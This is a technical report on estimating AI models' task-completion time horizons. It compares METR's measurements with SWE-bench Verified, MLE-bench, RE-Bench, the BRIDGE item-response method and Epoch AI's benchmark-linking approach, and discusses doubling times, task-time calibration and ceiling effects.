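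The short bucket comes out at 12 to 13 minutes with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and at 8 minutes with GLM 4.7. If it is set to 8 to 13 minutes and each horizon again keeps its place among the buckets, the doubling time between GPT-4 1106 and o1 would be roughly 105 to 150 days, compared with 73 days on the original times and 180 days on METR's suite. This would remove a good part of the discrepancy, but not all.

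The size of the original fixes adds a little support for the same conclusion, though lines of code are at best a rough guide to working time. The average number of changed lines rises 3.6-fold from the middle bucket to the long one, close to the fourfold rise in assigned time, but only 2.8-fold from the short bucket to the middle one, where assigned time rises almost eightfold.

Flawed tasks could produce some of this pattern. Brand and Denain estimate that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are invalid, which lowers success rates even on easy work. If a tenth of the tasks in every bucket were impossible, GPT-5's results would put the short bucket at 8.5 minutes instead of 12.6, still more than twice the assigned time. A more serious limitation is that all the models faced the same 42 tasks in the 1–4 hour bucket. If those tasks are unusually hard for their length, all these estimates are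 too high.

This check works only for models that still fail a fair number of tasks. By September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro had solved 97%, 95% and 100% of the tasks in the first three buckets, so its success rate no longer fell as tasks got longer and its slope could not be estimated. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark for that reason.

### Maintainers and contractors

A separate experiment in the METR paper shows how much measured task times depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's internal repositories and split one in two because it covered two unrelated pieces of work. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve each issue and had contractors from their pool of baseliners attempt some of the same issues. The paper gives both times for four of the resulting tasks.

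| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Difference (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 16 | 76 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 93 |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 | 14 | 64 |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 19 | 88 |

These pairs of times are the basis for METR's figure of 5 to 18 times. Even that understates the gap on issue 8, where the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it. (On the second part of issue 9, the contractor worked on a slight variant of the task.)

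The ratio varies more than threefold across these issues, but the difference ranges only from 64 to 93 minutes. This is roughly what we would see if contractors spent a fixed amount of time getting to know the code. That added time would make a five-minute fix many times longer but have a much smaller proportional effect on a four-hour one, so it would compress the short end of the time scale. However, all four issues were quick for the maintainers. On a longer job, a contractor might spend more than an hour and a half getting to know unfamiliar code, which would stretch the long end of the scale.

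Task times in METR's suite include some of this overhead. When the researchers reviewed recordings of 50 baseliner attempts, they found that on 5- to 15-minute tasks, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The SWE-bench estimates leave out the hours of familiarization. The same short fix therefore counts as a longer task in METR's suite than in SWE-bench Verified.

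The remaining question is whether maintainers' or contractors' times better predict what models can do. GPT-4o, the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted the same internal issues several times each. Maintainers graded the results by hand as they would a colleague's code, giving partial credit for solutions that needed small changes. Three of the issues took maintainers five minutes and contractors about 80 minutes on average. We can calculate each model's expected success rate at either length from its horizon on METR's suite and a slope of 0.6.

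| Model | Expected success at 5 minutes | Expected success at 80 minutes | Average score on the three issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 13% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 82% | 29% | 48% |
| o1 | 86% | 35% | 58% |

GPT-4o did as badly as expected from the contractors' time. The other two models scored between what would be expected from the contractors' time and from the maintainers' time, with o1 near the middle. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the models' results were consistent with contractor time and worse than expected from maintainer time. The table supports this only weakly, because it covers three issues and its average scores include partial credit, so they are not quite success rates.

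Contractors and models also had trouble with different things. The contractors often didn't know the tools in the codebase, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real project. Issue 11, for example, asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer finished it in five minutes and a contractor in an hour and a half, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts. It counts as a longer task when measured by contractor time, but its length still doesn't explain why the models never succeeded.

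OpenAI's question concerns an engineer who has spent a few hours in the codebase, which places them between a newcomer and a maintainer. Kwa and colleagues describe the SWE-bench estimates as representing the time of a maintainer with a lot of context, but a few hours gives an engineer far less context than that. The timings also fit an intermediate position. Baseliners took about eight times the assigned time on the shortest SWE-bench tasks, compared with 14 to 19 times the maintainers' time on METR's five-minute issues. Multiplying every SWE-bench estimate by the maintainer–contractor ratio would therefore overcorrect, and it would still leave the doubling time at 70 days. To make the two trends agree, the correction would have to shrink as tasks get longer.

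## Estimating horizons from published benchmark totals

METR's July 2025 study of nine benchmarks included a method for converting a total score, the only result that most leaderboards publish, into a time horizon. The method assumes that success falls with task length as steeply as on METR's own suite (β = 0.6), which leaves the horizon as the only unknown. It works reasonably well for mid-range scores, but gives poor estimates when the benchmark's true slope is far from 0.6 or when a model has solved nearly every task.

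### From one score to a horizon

A benchmark total is an average of success rates on tasks of different lengths. If a share wᵢ of the tasks take a person tᵢ minutes, a model with a time horizon of h should score

score = Σ wᵢ σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ tᵢ))

The right-hand side rises steadily with h, so only one horizon matches a given score, and a computer can find it by trial and error.

SWE-bench Verified has 194, 261, 42 and 3 tasks in its four time buckets, to which Kwa and colleagues assigned times of 3.9, 30, 120 and 480 minutes. Suppose a model solved 80% of the 500 tasks. With a horizon of one hour, it should solve 91%, 65%, 35% and 14% of the tasks in the four buckets, or 72% overall, which is too low. With a horizon of two hours, it should solve 81%, which is slightly too high. A horizon of 107 minutes gives 80%.

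When scores are available by difficulty bucket, METR estimates both β and h by maximum likelihood, choosing the pair of values that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 solved 84%, 65% and 26% of the tasks in the first three buckets, or about 69% of all the tasks. Its estimated horizon is 48 minutes from the total alone, while maximum likelihood on the three buckets gives 61 minutes, with a slope of 0.46.

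Using the buckets instead of the total raises the estimated 50% horizon slightly but lowers the 80% horizon from about 10 minutes to 7. The total provides no separate information about the 80% horizon, because fixing β at 0.6 makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon for every model.

With group scores, readers can also detect a bad fit, which they couldn't do from the 69% total alone. The curve that best fits GPT-5's three group scores predicts that the model would solve 39% of the tasks that take one to four hours, but it solved only 26%. As the earlier comparison of buckets showed, one possible reason is that 3.9 minutes is too short for the easiest tasks.

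Some evidence supports using one slope for all models. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found, like Nguyen and Fithian, that a shared slope predicted held-out results better than separate slopes or any other curve it tried. But both tests used METR's own tasks, so they don't show that the slope from METR's suite is right for another benchmark.

### What a few points are worth near the ceiling

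The same calculation gives the following horizons for other scores on SWE-bench Verified. The last column shows how much the horizon increases if the model solves five more tasks, which raises its score by one percentage point.

| Score | Time horizon | Expected failures on the 455 tasks under an hour | Expected failures on the 45 longer tasks | Effect of one more point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 minutes | 211 | 39 | +6% |
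| 80% | 1.8 hours | 76 | 24 | +9% |
| 90% | 5 hours | 35 | 15 | +16% |
| 95% | 13 hours | 17 | 8 | +33% |

Raising the benchmark score from 91% to 96% raises the estimated horizon from about 6 hours to 17, but only three of the 500 tasks are estimated to take longer than four hours. At a score of 95%, most of the expected failures are on tasks that take less than an hour, so the 13-hour horizon estimated from that score depends mainly on how often the model fails short tasks. The assumed slope is then used to extrapolate far beyond the lengths of the tasks.

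In an extreme case, a model that solved every task under an hour and none of the other 45 would score 91%, yet the method would give it a horizon of almost six hours.

METR's own estimates are also sensitive to easy tasks, but in the opposite direction. METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. With a fixed slope, the same improvement would raise the total and lengthen the horizon.

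Flawed tasks also affect the horizon estimate more when scores are near the ceiling. If 5% of the tasks in each bucket were impossible, a model scoring 80% would have solved 84% of the valid ones, and its horizon would be 2.6 hours instead of 1.8. For a model scoring 90%, the same correction raises the horizon from 5 hours to 12.

With scores by task-length bucket, a replicator can at least tell when to stop estimating horizons from a benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Pro's total of about 96% on SWE-bench Verified gives it a horizon of around 17 hours, but its bucket scores no longer fall with task length, so the benchmark cannot determine its horizon. A horizon estimated from a total should not be used if it is longer than nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, this rules out estimates from most totals above about 85%.

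### Checking the shortcut

METR tested the shortcut on its own suite and compared the results with horizons from the full data. The two sets of estimates differed by less than a factor of two, which is about as large as the uncertainty in the original estimates. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models.

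An error of that size is small compared with the differences between some fields. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software tasks. But the error is large for comparing a model with its successor, since it amounts to more than four months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The check was also easy to pass because the assumed slope came from the same suite.

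LiveCodeBench was a harder check of the shortcut because its slope is about 1.4. When METR used β = 0.6, the estimated horizons rose too fast.

The reason is easiest to see on a benchmark where every task takes the same time t. Rearranging the formula for a model that solves a share p of them gives

log₂ h = log₂ t + ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

The score determines the numerator, and dividing by β converts it to doublings. Dividing by 0.6 instead of 1.4 makes every difference between models, measured in doublings, 2.3 times as large.

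The stretch is smaller if the tasks vary in length. For example, a benchmark might have equal numbers of 8-, 20- and 40-minute problems and a true slope of 1.4. A model with a 10-minute horizon would score 29%, and a model with an 80-minute horizon would score 91%. With the slope set to 0.6, those scores give horizons of 6 minutes and more than 5 hours, which are 5.7 doublings apart instead of three. If the two models came out a year apart, the doubling time would appear to be about two months instead of four.

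A replicator who checks only a middling model can miss this error, because the two curves cross where the model solves around half of the problems, and either slope gives almost the same horizon there. Checking both a weak model and a strong one would expose the difference. A true slope below 0.6 would instead make progress look too slow.

### METR's results on the coding benchmarks

In mid-2025, METR found horizons of between 50 and just over 200 minutes on software and reasoning benchmarks including LiveCodeBench, doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite fell within both ranges, with a horizon of around 100 minutes and a recent doubling time of around four months. METR later summarised the wider study as showing similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels.

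For LiveCodeBench, the agreement supports exponential growth more than any exact rate, because the problem times are one person's estimates and the weak starting model, Claude 3 Haiku, probably makes growth look too fast. Horizons above 80 minutes, the longest problem time, are also extrapolations, though the steep slope reduces this problem. At β = 1.4, a model with a 160-minute horizon would still fail about a fifth of 80-minute problems, while one with a 320-minute horizon would fail only about 6%.

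The growth rate from METR's SWE-bench Verified rerun may instead be too low, because Epoch AI's runs did not include o1 or o3. On METR's suite, each had the longest horizon of any model when it came out. Without them, the frontier between December 2024 and mid-2025 is set by models that may not have been the strongest, and horizons that are too low near the end of a short series reduce the estimated growth rate. The rerun did remove the error that came from mixing scaffolds in the 2024 result, a 70-day doubling time.

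### Task times from commit histories

In an informal analysis, an online forum user replaced the developers' time estimates, which METR's rerun had kept, with times inferred from when commits (saved changes to the code) were made. The user corrected these times for pauses and assumed that the times for the SWE-bench Verified fixes followed a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The user then calculated each model's horizon from its benchmark total, as in METR's shortcut, using the average slope from METR's fits.

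These horizons grew exponentially and doubled about as fast as METR's. The modelling assumptions affected their levels but not the trend. The post only briefly sketches the method, so this is a promising idea rather than an established replication.

The stability of the trend is what the arithmetic would lead one to expect. For log-normal task times, a good approximation to the horizon is

log₂ h ≈ m + z √(s² + (1.7/β)²)

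Here m is the base-2 logarithm of the median task time, and s is the standard deviation of the task times, measured in doublings. The score is converted to z, its position on a standard bell curve, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 0.84 for 80% and 1.64 for 95%.

A different correction for pauses mostly changes m. If it makes every task twice as long, it doubles every horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. The spread, s, has a small effect on growth. With β = 0.6, the second term under the root is the square of 2.8 doublings, so increasing s from one doubling to two speeds up the estimated growth by only 15%. The slope has more influence than the spread, and the author took it from METR, so the replication is less independent than its new task times suggest.

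Commit timestamps record when a developer saved a change, not when the work began, so a fix saved in a single commit has no interval to measure. Correcting for pauses also requires guessing which gaps were breaks and which were thinking time. The correction could add much more to a short fix than to a long one, which would change s as well as m.

### Predicting horizons from error rates

A second informal attempt used no task times. Soon after Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, a forum commenter compared METR's horizons for six models with their SWE-bench error rates (the share of tasks each model failed). The models were both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1, o3 and o4-mini. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, a straight line fit the data with an r² of 0.96.

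The line predicted a time horizon of 110 minutes for a score of 72.7% and 6 to 6.5 hours for a score of 85%. Between those scores, the horizon grows roughly with the inverse square of the error rate, so halving the error rate would about quadruple the horizon.

An r² of 0.96 is limited evidence here, because the line has two free parameters and is fitted to only six points, and because almost any two measures that improve with each generation of models will be strongly correlated. Checking the line's predictions for models not used to fit it is a better test.

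Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026) collects the scores Anthropic reported for its own models. GPT-5's horizon comes from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and its score comes from a reply there. The table compares METR's measurements with the commenter's line, extended through its two published predictions, and with the total-score method at β = 0.6. METR's figures come from its original suite, except Opus 4.6's, which comes from TH1.1.

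| Model | SWE-bench Verified score | Total-score method (minutes) | Error-rate line (minutes) | METR suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 35 | Used in the fit | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 62 | 110 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 70 | 127 | 114 |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 73 | 132 | 137 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 86 | 159 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 115 | 229 | 289 |
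| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.4% | 121 | 242 | 719 |

The line's predictions were fairly accurate at first. From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5, all five are within 50% of METR's measurements and inside their confidence intervals. But those intervals are wide, and the one for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to 21 hours. The agreement also depends on the version of METR's suite, because METR raised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes in TH1.1, well above the predicted 132.

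A METR researcher made a similar inference without a formula. Based on the Claude 4 models' SWE-bench scores, the researcher expected Claude Opus 4 to have a time horizon of more than two hours on METR's tasks. METR measured 86 minutes on the original suite and 101 minutes on TH1.1.

The line then predicted far too short a horizon for Opus 4.6, four hours when METR measured 12. Part of that gap may come from five machine learning problems on which the model did very well. METR found that they are the main reason the horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Even the lower figure is 1.8 times the prediction, and it is longer than the line's forecast for a score of 85%, which Opus 4.6 did not reach.

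By then, the benchmark had largely stopped separating the strongest Claude models. Opus 4.6 scored half a point higher than Opus 4.5, and Keenable notes that this was an average over 25 trials with a modified prompt. On METR's suite, the horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. No formula based on the SWE-bench total alone could have turned half a point into that increase without giving absurd results for other models.

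### Slower growth in 2025

The total-score column also gives a growth rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart, and the horizon rose from 35 to 115 minutes between them, doubling every 158 days. On METR's original suite, the horizon doubled every 115 days between the same two models. In 2024, by contrast, growth was faster on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's suite.

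A trend based on two models is rough, and Anthropic changed its testing setup over the period. Still, flawed tasks could explain most of the difference. If no model could solve the 5 to 10% of tasks that Brand and Denain consider invalid, and those tasks were spread evenly over the buckets, the doubling time would be 136 days at 5% and 111 days at 10%. The correction shortens the doubling time because impossible tasks lower the stronger model's estimated horizon by more doublings than the weaker model's.

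DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of about 96% means that no more than about 4% of the tasks can be strictly impossible. But faulty tests may reject most correct solutions and still accept one that closely follows the original fix, which a later model may have seen in training. Those tests would then lower scores in 2025 but not in 2026. A replicator could check this by recalculating every model's score without the tasks that reviewers judged invalid, which requires results for individual tasks instead of totals.

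## Machine-learning engineering benchmarks and human times inferred from model results

Benchmarks of machine learning engineering, the work of preparing data and training predictive models on it, rarely record how long their tasks take people. In February 2026, researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, proposed inferring those times from AI models' results, assuming that tasks only strong models solve also take people longer. Their method, BRIDGE, gives a doubling time of about six months, close to METR's. But it takes its time scale from METR's tasks, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

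### Why MLE-bench and RE-Bench resist the standard method

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. An AI agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor to produce a file of predictions. A program scores the file against the competition's final leaderboard, and the main result is the share of attempts that would have won a medal.

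Medals are awarded by rank. Bronze goes to the top 10% in competitions with at least 1,000 teams and to the top 40% in those with fewer than 250. The leaderboards don't record hours worked, and contestants often have weeks or months. Unlike a bug fix, an entry has no natural end, because a contestant can keep improving it. The difficulty of earning a medal also changes over time, since someone entering a 2013 competition today has much better tools than the original contestants had.

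The closest thing to a human time is a complexity level, for which Chan and colleagues estimated whether an experienced engineer would need under two hours, two to ten hours, or more than ten hours to produce "a sensible solution", excluding training time. But such a solution may fall far short of a medal.

| Complexity | Competitions | Medals, o1-preview | Medals, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 2 hours) | 22 | 34.3% | 19.0% |
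| Medium (2 to 10 hours) | 38 | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| High (over 10 hours) | 15 | 10.0% | 5.6% |

Both models did worse on Medium competitions than on Low ones, but no worse on High than on Medium. The lack of a further drop might be chance. If High competitions take 4.5 times as long as Medium ones, a slope of 0.6 implies that o1-preview would win medals in about 2.6% of them. The observed 10% is only about one standard error higher, assuming that o1-preview either consistently wins a medal in a given competition or consistently fails to. The results by level are therefore too imprecise to show whether longer competitions are harder for models.

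Scores also depend heavily on the setup. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. If all the competitions were equally long and the slope were 0.6, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds would correspond to a 17-fold difference in time horizon. Allowing 100 hours instead of 24 raised GPT-4o's score to 11.8%, which would lengthen the horizon by about half.

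A replicator also can't tell how an agent would perform with a six-hour limit from its performance six hours into a longer run. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a machine learning agent's performance after the same number of hours varied significantly with the total time allowed. The agent seems to adapt its strategy to the time limit.

RE-Bench has a well-defined human time, but it is the same for every task, eight hours. Kwa and colleagues counted a run as a success if it reached the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

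RE-Bench tasks all have the same length, so they cannot by themselves show how success falls as tasks get longer. If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts, its time horizon is about 20 minutes if the slope of that decline is 0.3, 1.6 hours if it is 0.6 and 3.6 hours if it is 1.2. The growth rate of the time horizon is just as uncertain. METR avoids the problem by combining RE-Bench with shorter tasks.

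### Difficulty from model results

Item response theory (IRT), which Nguyen and Fithian used on METR's tasks, comes from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people answering them from the same table of right and wrong answers. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, applied its two-parameter version to AI models:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here P is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same logistic function as in METR's formula. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The task's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 98% of the time if a = 4.

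METR's formula has the same form, but it uses the logarithm of measured human time as the difficulty and has a slope for each model instead of each task. IRT doesn't need human times because it estimates difficulty from the models' results.

IRT also accounts for which models attempted each task. A raw success rate doesn't, so a task looks easy if only strong models have tried it. When Liu and colleagues used success rates in place of IRT difficulties, the human times they inferred were systematically too short.

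IRT difficulties have no natural unit or zero point. Adding five to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every discrimination parameter a. The results can show that one task is harder than another, but estimating how many hours either takes requires other information.

### From difficulty to hours

BRIDGE gets the hours from METR's 170 tasks, in five steps:

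1. Pool successes and failures from METR's suite, SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench, GDPval (work tasks from 44 occupations) and Cybench (security challenges). METR ran each model several times per task, so a pair counts as a success if at least half the runs succeeded.
2. Fit the IRT model to the pooled table, about half of which has results.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the logarithm of human time from difficulty, using only METR's tasks.
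4. Use that line to predict a human time for every other task.
5. Take the ablest model from each two-month period, convert its ability to a human time with the same line, and fit a trend against release date.

In the third step, each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, or 1.18 doublings. The line accounts for 81% of the variation in log human time among METR's tasks (R² = 0.81).

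Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a straight-line relationship between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon. They argue that if capability grows exponentially, ability rises steadily over time. METR found that the logarithm of the time horizon also rises steadily, so the two should be proportional. This argument assumes METR's trend, which the method is supposed to reproduce. The fit to METR's tasks is better evidence for the line because it doesn't use release dates.

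Even so, a curve can fit well overall and still be flat in places, as Nguyen and Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes. BRIDGE cannot reliably tell a 5-minute task from a 25-minute one if both are equally hard for models, and many SWE-bench Verified tasks are in that range.

### Three tasks from each competition

To limit computing costs, Liu and colleagues used 38 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, 20 rated Low and 18 rated Medium or High. They turned each competition into three tasks with yes-or-no results: producing a valid submission, scoring above the median, and winning any medal. This gives 114 tasks.

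Splitting the competitions gives a wider range of difficulty than the medal score alone. The predicted times for a valid submission range from under a minute to several hours, while most of those for a medal are between 4 and 64 hours.

Liu and colleagues point out that this order matches the intuition that competitive entries take more experimentation. But the scoring rules would make the order almost inevitable even if human time had nothing to do with difficulty. An entry must be valid and above the median to win a medal, so a model can't have more medals than valid submissions.

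The sizes of the gaps also come entirely from models. For example, Chan and colleagues report that o1-preview made a valid submission in 82.8% of attempts, beat the median in 29.4% and won a medal in 16.9%. If a = 1 for all three tasks, BRIDGE's conversion makes beating the median take about seven times as long as producing a valid file, and a medal another 1.8 times as long. If a = 2, those factors shrink to 2.7 and 1.3. (o1-preview was not among the models that Liu and colleagues had MLE-bench results for, so this is only an illustration.)

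The 114 tasks also provide less information than 114 independent tasks would. One crash can fail all three tasks in a competition, but the IRT model treats their results as independent given ability and difficulty.

### How well the predicted times match human times

Liu and colleagues compared the predictions with human times on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the median prediction rises from each time bucket to the next, and the predictions match the buckets much better than estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 do. The language models' estimates cover too narrow a range, which would make horizons appear to grow too slowly in any replication that relied on such estimates.

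However, matching the buckets does not clearly show that the conversion is accurate. METR's times include more of the time spent learning unfamiliar code than the developers' estimates do, so a perfect conversion from METR's scale should give longer times than the developers' estimates, at least for short tasks.

BRIDGE's predictions centre on 4 to 15 minutes, although the developers estimated that 61% of the tasks take longer than 15 minutes. SWE-bench Verified tasks are apparently easier for models than METR tasks that take people equally long. One likely reason is that OpenAI removed unclear issues. Another is that many of the pooled results come from agents entered on the SWE-bench leaderboard, whose developers may have tuned them for its tasks.

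On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions are between half and twice the recorded time, with an R² of 0.45. The recorded time is that of the first team to solve the challenge, so it is faster than a typical time. The comparison also leaves out challenges that no model solved, whose difficulty IRT cannot estimate reliably.

The 92.3% sounds more impressive than the R², because the remaining challenges probably don't vary much in length. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the two figures imply that guessing one typical time for every challenge would be accurate to within a factor of two for about 80% of them.

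Nobody has checked the MLE-bench predictions this way, because there are no measured times to compare them with. The complexity levels would allow a rough check of whether predicted times rise from Low to High, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

### Six months and two hours

According to BRIDGE, the 50% time horizon doubles about every six months and is roughly two hours for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5. METR also measured this model.

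| | BRIDGE | METR, original suite | METR, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, models from 2019 | Not reported | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time, models from 2023 | Not reported | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, BRIDGE's own period | About 180 days | Not reported | Not reported |
| Horizon of the best model of late 2025 | About 120 minutes | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

BRIDGE's growth rate falls between METR's long-run and recent rates on the original suite, which supplied BRIDGE's human times. BRIDGE's horizon for the best model is well under half of METR's.

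Part of both differences may come from the direction of the regression. BRIDGE predicts human time from difficulty, which is the right choice for estimating how long a new task takes people. METR's time horizon is the human completion time at which a model solves half of the tasks, so estimating it requires predicting difficulty from human time.

When points scatter around a line, regressing human time on difficulty gives a different slope from regressing difficulty on human time. Reversing BRIDGE's regression makes human time rise faster with difficulty by a factor of 1/R², or 1.23, which shortens the doubling time from six months to about 4.9, or 148 days.

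The change also lengthens the horizons of strong models. The two lines cross at the average calibration task, which takes about four minutes if we use the midpoint of the range for each of METR's three sources. Two hours is 4.9 doublings above four minutes, and multiplying those doublings by 1.23 raises the horizon to nearly four and a half hours. This rough correction would remove most of the gap in level.

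The two-hour figure is also weak because the pooled data include only SWE-bench Verified results for Claude Opus 4.5, and strong models fail few tasks on that benchmark. The model's ability estimate therefore uses no results from machine-learning engineering or METR's tasks.

BRIDGE's 80% horizons grow at a similar rate, doubling every six to seven months. The best model's 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a third of its 50% horizon, whereas METR's 80% horizons are a quarter to a sixth of the corresponding 50% horizons. This difference is expected because BRIDGE calculates task times from difficulty, so tasks with the same predicted time are equally hard by definition, while METR's tasks with the same measured time vary widely in difficulty.

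At the 80% level, BRIDGE places OpenAI's o3 below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. This result is harder to accept because o3's 50% horizon on METR's suite is nearly four times that of the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning helps more on tasks where success is uncertain than on those a model can do reliably. A poor match between the benchmarks' scales could also explain the ranking, since the pooled data contain no METR results for o3.

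### What BRIDGE takes from METR

BRIDGE's growth rate is the product of two numbers. At a doubling time of six months, the ability of the best models rises by about 1.7 units a year, and each unit is worth 1.18 doublings of human time:

1.7 × 1.18 ≈ 2 doublings a year

The conversion factor of 1.18 comes entirely from METR's human times. If those times put a fifth too many doublings between short and long tasks, METR's trend and BRIDGE's would both be a fifth too fast, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

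The figure of 1.7 units a year is based on results from other benchmarks, but it isn't fully independent of METR's suite. Only six models have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified: GPT-4 1106, GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3 Opus, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models largely determine how difficulty on SWE-bench Verified translates into difficulty on METR's suite.

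BRIDGE adjusts task difficulties so that each model can have the same ability on every benchmark. It discards the developers' time estimates and assigns new times that fit a single ability scale, which hides most of the disagreement between benchmarks. This makes it hard to detect the kind of disagreement that Kwa and colleagues found between SWE-bench Verified and METR's suite.

A shared scale also hides differences between fields. Suppose some machine learning tasks take people one hour but are as hard for models as METR's four-hour tasks. BRIDGE would predict that they take people four hours. Models with a four-hour horizon on METR's suite would then appear to have the same horizon on these tasks, although their true horizon on them is one hour.

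Liu and colleagues report that the best models reach 50% success at about 1.4 to 2.5 hours, depending on the benchmark. The formula guarantees similar results across benchmarks, because a model always has a 50% chance of success when a task's difficulty equals the model's ability, and the same line converts that difficulty to hours on every benchmark. The narrow range therefore cannot show that models are equally good at software and machine learning. METR, using separate human times, found very large differences between some fields.

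MLE-bench's link to the time scale is even weaker, because no model has results on both MLE-bench and METR's suite. The two are linked through other benchmarks, mainly SWE-bench Verified, which 10 of the 13 models with MLE-bench results were also tested on. If models' relative strengths differ between fixing software and training predictive models, the predicted times will partly reflect that difference.

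Liu and colleagues tested whether gaps in the data matter by deleting results at random and refitting the IRT model. Even with 70% of the results removed, the ranking of tasks by difficulty had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking, and the ranking of models had a correlation of 0.98. But random deletion leaves many links between benchmarks intact, and growth rates depend on the distances between models, which can change even when the rankings don't. Removing each of the six linking models in turn and recalculating the doubling time would be a more relevant test.

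BRIDGE is most informative about the period after February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. That was the last model with METR results in the pooled data, so ability estimates for later models come from other benchmarks. Those estimates kept rising at a similar rate, though they could have levelled off or risen much faster. This is evidence that METR's trend continued on a scale METR helped to set, but it is not a separate trend for MLE-bench.

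### Linking whole benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a related approach for Epoch AI, using benchmark totals instead of results on individual tasks. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the tasks in a benchmark are closer together in difficulty. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is one of the 38, but neither MLE-bench nor RE-Bench is.

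Total scores are available for many more benchmarks than task-level results are, and the method can compare a strong model with a weak one even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks. But it can't estimate how long individual tasks take. Its results also depend on how tasks are grouped into benchmarks, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it about twice the weight.

To express capability in human time, Ho and colleagues used METR's published horizons. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models METR had measured and tested it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. The resulting formula, in minutes, is

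time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The table compares METR's measurements on the original suite with the values the line gives for these models' capability scores. Some of the models may also have been used to fit the line.

| Model | Capability | Predicted horizon (minutes) | METR (minutes) | METR ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 1.81 | 8 | 18 | 2.2 |
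| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 1.97 | 15 | 29 | 2.0 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 | 39 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 1.5 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 110 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 137 | 0.8 |

The formula puts the Claude models' horizons at one-half to two-thirds of what METR measured, while its predictions for OpenAI's models are closer and sometimes too high. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in benchmark scores, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a visual geography test. A single capability number averages over such differences, so a software horizon predicted from it can be off by a factor of two.

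Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The formula converts this to a doubling time of 4.1 months, or 3.4 to 5.0 months across the interval. The paper's main text gives about five months, but the calculation in a footnote gives about four. METR estimates the doubling time since 2023 at about 5.4 months on the original suite and 4.3 months on TH1.1.

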